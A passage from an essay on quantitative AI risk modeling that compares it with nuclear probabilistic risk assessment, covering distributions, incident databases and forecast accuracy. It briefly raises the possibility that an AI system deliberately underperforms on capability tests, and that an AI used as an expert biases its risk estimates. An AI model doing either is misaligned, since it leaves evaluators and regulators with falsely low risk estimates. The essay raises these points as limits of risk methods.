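Nobody can yet compare these models with actual catastrophes, because the catastrophes haven't happened, but some parts can be tested sooner. One SaferAI model predicts a large increase in the number of ransomware attacks per criminal group once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench. Murray and colleagues expect that threat-intelligence companies would be able to see such an increase. They also plan to register predictions before controlled studies of how much AI helps attackers. A failed prediction would show that something in the model was wrong, though the cause might be hard to find because AI capabilities and attackers'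 habits are both changing so fast.

### What AI modelers cite from nuclear practice

Several of these researchers cite nuclear practice. Jackson and colleagues single out the Reactor Safety Study as an inspiration, but add that its method assumes analysts can list the ways a system can fail, which is much harder for general-purpose AI. Wisakanto and colleagues take event sequences and uncertainty tracking from PRA. Murray and colleagues cite the nuclear industry's use of expert panels and Monte Carlo simulation, and a 2016 NRC paper on running such panels.

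The lognormal is not one of the things these models borrowed from nuclear practice. SaferAI, which cites nuclear work in the most detail, considered lognormals and chose other distributions. Squiggle's developers presented their lognormal notation as a convenience. Anyone who wants a positive, skewed distribution from two numbers is likely to think of a lognormal, so the resemblance between a Squiggle range and a nuclear one from 1975 is not evidence that one came from the other.

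## Which parts of the nuclear practice suit AI risk models?

The Reactor Safety Study could describe failure rates with error factors partly because American reactors had dozens of similar pumps and diesel generators, the equipment changed slowly, and utilities reported failures. The study only needed answers within a factor of ten, and analysts could later correct the ranges using failure counts from years of operation. Someone who enters "1 to 100" into an AI risk model uses the same lognormal distribution but may have none of these advantages.

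### Copies of one model

The 51 diesel generators in the 1972 records were separate machines with their own wear and maintenance crews, so their failures gave some idea of how diesels differ. Copies of an AI model are identical, so a flaw in one is in all of them, and a million copies reveal no more about how models differ than one copy.

Identical copies of a model make common failures easy to count. If a developer checks 10 million requests and finds 200 harmful answers, the estimated rate is one in 50,000, accurate to within about 12 percent. By comparison, the 1972 survey of reactors had only 303 failures across all kinds of components. But the developer's rate holds only for requests like the ones in the sample, so it doesn't apply to a criminal who tries hundreds of phrasings until one works.

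Reactor analysts could also calculate a plant's risk from the failure rates of its parts, such as pumps. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that an engineer can do the same for a power grid, using the failure rates of its generators, transformers and breakers, but that nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts like these. A fault tree for an AI system therefore has no components comparable to a reactor's pumps.

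Many inputs to AI risk models describe people rather than software, and the nuclear practice suits these inputs better. Criminal groups attack many companies every year, so the number of attempts per group is a rate that varies from group to group, much as a failure rate varies from plant to plant. Attacks with biological weapons are much rarer. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of recent attacks puts an upper limit on their frequency. Reactor analysts had the same kind of evidence about large pipe breaks.

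### Counting incidents

Public databases of AI incidents are the closest equivalent to the failure reports that utilities filed. But they contain only incidents that became public or that someone chose to submit, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), and some of the best known rely on news articles. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) reports that seven submitters had supplied more than 70 percent of the entries in one of them, the AI Incident Database.

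*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a funnel of six stages that an incident has to pass to reach a database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognize that AI caused it, record it and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident. Biases at these stages multiply. If 80 percent of one kind of incident passes each stage and 50 percent of another kind does, the database ends up with 26 percent of the first kind and 1.6 percent of the second. A reader who compared the two counts would overestimate the first kind relative to the second by a factor of 17.

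The missing incidents are not a random selection. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that sudden and alarming events get reported, while slow harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot rarely produce a single event to report. The people who classified the incidents also disagreed fairly often about what had gone wrong. They scored 0.67 on a standard measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, below the usual threshold for firm conclusions. Reactor analysts had a milder version of this problem when deciding whether a leaking pump had failed.

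A failure rate also needs a denominator. In *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies disclosed to the US securities regulator, OpenAI has more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. OpenAI's systems may fail more often, but OpenAI may also have more users or get more attention from journalists. An analyst who has only a list of incidents cannot divide failures by an estimated number of demands or hours, as the Reactor Safety Study's analysts could. The 2026 study's researchers also could not observe what the incidents cost, although cost is one of the four terms in SaferAI's equation for cyberattacks.

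Jackson and colleagues report that the common systems for tracking software vulnerabilities don't usually record whether AI played a part. As attackers come to use AI for everything, recent cyberattacks made without it will also become harder to find, so the baseline for measuring AI's effect will disappear. Jackson and colleagues suggest that controlled studies with recruited participants may then be the only way to measure that effect.

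Reporting rules could improve the records of AI incidents. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* quotes a draft code of practice that calls for the chain of events and a root cause. Nuclear data improved in a similar way. Plants first wrote reports without expecting anyone to calculate failure rates from them, and later a database covered every plant.

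### Answers within a factor of ten

Order-of-magnitude estimates can be good enough to decide where to put defenses. If an attack needs several steps, its expected damage is a product, so halving the chance of success at one step halves the total, whatever the other numbers are. An analyst can therefore be wrong about the total by a factor of ten and still be right about which defense helps most. Jackson and colleagues count it as a good sign when two models agree on the order in which to adopt defenses, even if their figures for yearly damage are very different. The Lewis Committee likewise trusted the Reactor Safety Study's ranking of accidents more than its probabilities.

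Wide uncertainty is a much bigger problem when a model has to show that damage is above or below a threshold. Murray and colleagues want their models to support claims such as being 90 percent confident that a system would cause more than a billion dollars of expected damage a year. For a lognormal damage estimate with an error factor of 10, the median must be at least 6 billion dollars to support that claim. To support 90 percent confidence that the damage is below a billion, the median must be under about 170 million. Medians between those two figures, which are a factor of 36 apart, support neither claim.

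An error in a growth rate can also quickly compound to more than a factor of ten. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quoted a retrospective on Ajeya Cotra's and Tom Davidson's forecasts of AI progress. Both forecasts were close on how much companies would spend and on the price of computing power, but far off on algorithmic progress, the improvement in what a given amount of computing can achieve. Algorithmic progress turned out to be 200 percent a year, a tripling that compounds to a factor of 243 in five years. A forecaster who assumed 50 percent a year would expect a factor of about 8.

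### Equipment that changes within a year

Diesel generators became about seven times as reliable between 1972 and 2000, or roughly 7 percent better each year. At that pace, the true failure rate took about 16 years to move from the middle of the study's range to the bottom. AI revenue has grown much faster. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew about 4.8-fold in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* At that pace, revenue would have passed the top of a range with an error factor of 3 around the starting figure in just over eight months. Revenue doesn't measure risk, but the number of attackers who use AI may grow in step with the number of other users.

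Scores on the benchmarks that AI risk models depend on changed as quickly. On Cybench, which SaferAI used to connect AI capabilities to cyberattacks, the best score rose from 35 to 82 percent in 2025. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the best score rose from about 40 percent at the end of 2025 to 94 percent by September 2026.

A range for an AI risk needs a date and the name of the AI model it describes. Wisakanto and colleagues write of a "time-varying failure surface," because developers keep retraining their models and a system may itself discover ways to fail that nobody anticipated. Defenders and attackers also adapt, sometimes during a single attack. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe generally agreed that modelers should update a risk model when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI system,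 and not only on fixed dates. Some doubted that the field had enough money and people to keep up.

### Forecasts that have come due

Nobody can yet check an estimate of an AI catastrophe, but many forecasts of AI progress now have answers. Epoch AI's article analyzes a survey of 421 people, most of them early in their careers in AI, who made forecasts for the end of 2025:

| Quantity | Median forecast | Outcome |
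|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top US problem | 2% | 0.6% |

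The forecasts of benchmark scores were fairly good, except for Cybench, but the forecasts of effects on the world were worse. This is a problem for models that estimate damage in dollars from benchmark scores. The respondents also gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did.

These are medians, so they don't show whether anyone's ranges were wide enough. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts from the previous 18 months, including five of Todd's own with ranges. Three outcomes fell inside the range, and the other two showed much faster progress than the range allowed. If these were 90 percent intervals, a well-calibrated forecaster would miss two or more out of five about 8 percent of the time. Five forecasts are too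 few to prove overconfidence, but both misses underestimated progress for the same reason. Todd had been unsure whether a recent acceleration would last, and chose numbers between the faster trend and the older, slower one.

Forecasters with a broader view did worse. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, including superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting world events. On four questions about AI progress, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 percent to what happened, and experts gave 24.6 percent. Superforecasters gave 2.3 percent to AI reaching a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6 percent. General progress in AI probably caused all four surprises, so they are not independent. Todd also cites a December 2024 survey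 of over 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a major open mathematics problem was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous problems, in September 2026, and hundreds of other important ones by October.

Some AI forecasts overestimate progress. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that the team had expected a score of 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best result was 74.5 percent. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament also greatly overestimated progress in capturing carbon dioxide from the air.

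Language models standing in for experts also give ranges that are too narrow. In *QuantSightBench* (2026), a test of numerical forecasting, the models' 90 percent intervals contained the answer between about 62 percent of the time, for the worst model, and 79 percent, for the best. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which stood in for the experts in SaferAI's nine risk models, reached about 70 percent at a low reasoning setting. The test questions were not about AI risk, where a model might do better or worse.

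In the tournament, participants' accuracy on the short-term questions that had been settled was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of existential risk, so finding the best short-term forecaster does not identify the most reliable estimate.

### A chain of five probabilities

An AI risk model often multiplies the probabilities of several steps. Suppose an attack needs five steps, and an analyst gives each step's probability a lognormal distribution with a median of 0.3 and an error factor of 3. The 90 percent interval for each step runs from 0.1 to 0.9, but 3.6 percent of each distribution lies above 1, so about one simulation run in six contains at least one impossible probability.

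If the five steps are independent, the formulas for a lognormal product give:

median = 0.3⁵ = 0.0024

s = 0.668 × √5 = 1.49, so the error factor is 11.7

mean = 0.0024 × exp(1.49²/2) = 0.0074

The result is about a 0.7 percent chance that the attack succeeds, and nothing about it looks wrong. Capping every draw at 1 would lower the mean only to 0.63 percent.

The steps are unlikely to be independent, though, because AI capabilities tend to improve together. In the extreme case, one uncertain number sets all five probabilities, as one uncertain failure rate can apply to several identical pumps. The product is then that number to the fifth power. Its median is still 0.0024, but the standard deviation of its logarithm is 5 × 0.668, or 3.34, and its mean is:

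0.0024 × exp(3.34²/2) = 0.64

The mean chance of a successful attack has risen from 0.7 percent to 64 percent, above the distribution's 95th percentile of 59 percent. About 94 percent of that mean comes from draws in which every step has a probability above 1. Half of the mean comes from draws above 2.8, which occur about once in 2,400 runs.

The next table repeats the calculation with other distributions for each step. The first beta distribution has the same median as the lognormal, and its 90 percent interval is 0.03 to 0.79. The second has the same 90 percent interval as the lognormal, 0.1 to 0.9, which gives the beta a median of 0.5.

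| Curve for each step | Mean of the product, independent steps | Mean of the product, fully coupled steps |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 0.0074 | 0.64 |
| Lognormal, draws above 1 reset to 1 | 0.0063 | 0.076 |
| Beta with the same median | 0.0045 | 0.051 |
| Beta with the same interval | 0.031 | 0.13 |

With the curves that stay below 1 and keep the median at 0.3, coupling raises the mean about 11 or 12 times. A model that assumes independence misses this real effect. The rest of the lognormal's 87-fold increase comes from impossible values above 1.

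Bounded curves still require care. With independent steps, the means from the two betas differ by a factor of seven, because the range "0.1 to 0.9" alone doesn't specify whether the middle is 0.3 or 0.5.

People also give impossible values when no curve is involved. Some respondents to the 2025 survey forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, which Epoch AI estimates is the highest possible score. Epoch AI suspects they had not thought about the limit.

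SaferAI's models use beta distributions and draw all of a run's numbers from one specialist, so they partly address both problems. But Murray and colleagues say the models leave out some dependencies, such as the link between the number of attackers and their chance of success. Suppose there are equally likely to be 100 or 300 attackers, and each attacker's chance of success is equally likely to be 10 or 30 percent. The expected number of successes is 40 if the two values are unrelated, but 50 if the high values always occur together. Murray and colleagues also describe a shared error that could affect every estimate. If testers fail to bring out an AI system's full abilities, or the system deliberately underperforms, all the risk estimates that analysts derive from its scores will be too low.

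### When a lognormal is still a good choice

Lognormals still suit quantities that have no upper limit and whose estimates may be off by powers of ten, such as the number of attacks or the cost of each one. SaferAI's PERT curves are too narrow for such quantities. A modeler can also multiply independent lognormals by hand. For example, if the yearly number of attacks and the cost per attack are independent and have error factors of 3 and 10, total damage has an error factor of about 13. Readers can check that in a minute, and they need only two numbers per input to rebuild or challenge the model.

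The main argument against using a lognormal for costs is that its upper tail can dominate the mean. Suppose the median attack costs 100,000 dollars and the 95th percentile is 10 million. A lognormal then gives a mean of 5 million dollars, and 88 percent of that mean comes from the top 5 percent of the distribution, where the analyst may have no data. The real distribution must have an upper limit, because a company or a whole economy can lose only a finite amount. The lognormal also has a single peak, so it would fit poorly if AI has either a small effect on a kind of attack or a very large one, with little in between.

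An analyst can use error factors for probabilities by applying them to the odds. A probability of 0.3 is odds of 0.43 to 1. Dividing and multiplying those odds by an error factor of 3 gives 0.14 and 1.29, which are probabilities of 13 and 56 percent. The probability stays between 0 and 1 however large the error factor is.

### Arguments over importing PRA

Wisakanto and colleagues argue for using PRA on AI mainly because present methods test selected capabilities and don't write down their assumptions. In their view, PRA has a good record of finding the important accident scenarios in complicated systems, estimating rare events and giving different parts of an organization a common vocabulary. Murray and colleagues add that numbers make a prediction easier to refute. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and the yearly figures don't change, someone has to review the model, whereas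 a prediction of "significantly" more damage could fit almost any result. Numbers also allow comparison with other industries. US aviation regulators, for example, require failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

The usual objection is that nobody can list all the ways a general-purpose AI system might fail. Jackson and colleagues note that such a system operates in open-ended situations and can fail in ways that hide the error. Wisakanto and colleagues support PRA but concede much of this. They compare the task to modeling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running, and they replaced exact probabilities with broad bands partly for this reason.

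Jackson and colleagues also point out that a risk model cannot be shown to be right without comparing it with outcomes, and those outcomes are the disasters it is supposed to help prevent. The Reactor Safety Study had the same problem with core melts. The NRC withdrew its support for the study's overall risk figure but kept using its methods, which supports using PRA for AI while distrusting its totals. The comparison is limited because the NRC could check the parts of the study that dealt with ordinary equipment.

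Expert judgment fills most of the gaps, and people disagree about how far to rely on it. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) defends it by citing the NRC's use of expert panels, and predicts that tests resembling real conditions will later replace some of the judgment. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly explored when such panels are appropriate for advanced AI. The NRC's panel on pipe breaks could estimate the frequency of a break relative to a known reference case, but there is no such case for loss of control over an AI system.

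Using language models as experts costs less than using human panels, but Jackson and colleagues consider it circular to use AI to estimate the risks of AI, since a capable system might one day bias its answers. Human panels don't have this conflict of interest, though some of their members may work for AI companies.

### Habits worth borrowing

Beta distributions are the easiest part of the nuclear practice to adopt, and SaferAI has already adopted them. Their other advantage is that they are simple to update once there are results. Suppose specialists' judgment about one step of an attack matches the first beta in the table above, which has a = 1, b = 1.94 and a mean of 0.34. In a controlled study, 4 of 20 novices with access to an AI system complete the step. Adding the counts gives a = 5 and b = 17.94, and the mean falls to 0.22. The novices are not criminals, so an analyst might count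 each participant as half, which gives a mean of 0.23. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) calls this kind of updating the natural framework for AI risk because new evaluations arrive constantly.

AI modelers also have good reason to widen ranges, especially those from language models. If a model's 90 percent intervals contain the answer only 70 percent of the time, and its misses fall equally on both sides, an error factor of 3 should be about 5.7 and one of 10 should be about 39. However, widening a lognormal raises its mean, and nuclear analysts in the 1980s often widened their ranges too much. A forecast that is too slow needs a higher median rather than a wider range. Todd's two misses were of this kind, and by the end of 2025 Todd had moved to the faster trend and was forecasting more accurately.

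Modelers should report the mean next to the median. In the five-step chain with independent steps, the median is 0.24 percent and the mean is 0.74 percent, and a reader who sees only one can't tell how much the rare bad cases contribute. Rerunning the model with a different curve, and once with the steps coupled, takes little extra time. The four curves in the table gave estimates from 0.5 to 64 percent for the same attack, and that range is more useful to a decision maker than any single estimate. Jackson and colleagues also recommend comparing several models with different structures, since changing the curves cannot reveal a missing step.

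Each range also needs a written source. A reader of the sample form in the NRC's 1983 guide could not have traced an error factor of 20 to the study the form cited. Jackson and colleagues want modelers to record the evidence and level of confidence behind every assumption, so that they can see which assumptions a new event has overturned. For the number of ransomware attempts per group, the record might include the threat reports and specialists behind the range, the AI system the specialists had in mind, and the date. It might also include what would make the range out of date, such as the release of a system that can solve all of BountyBench.
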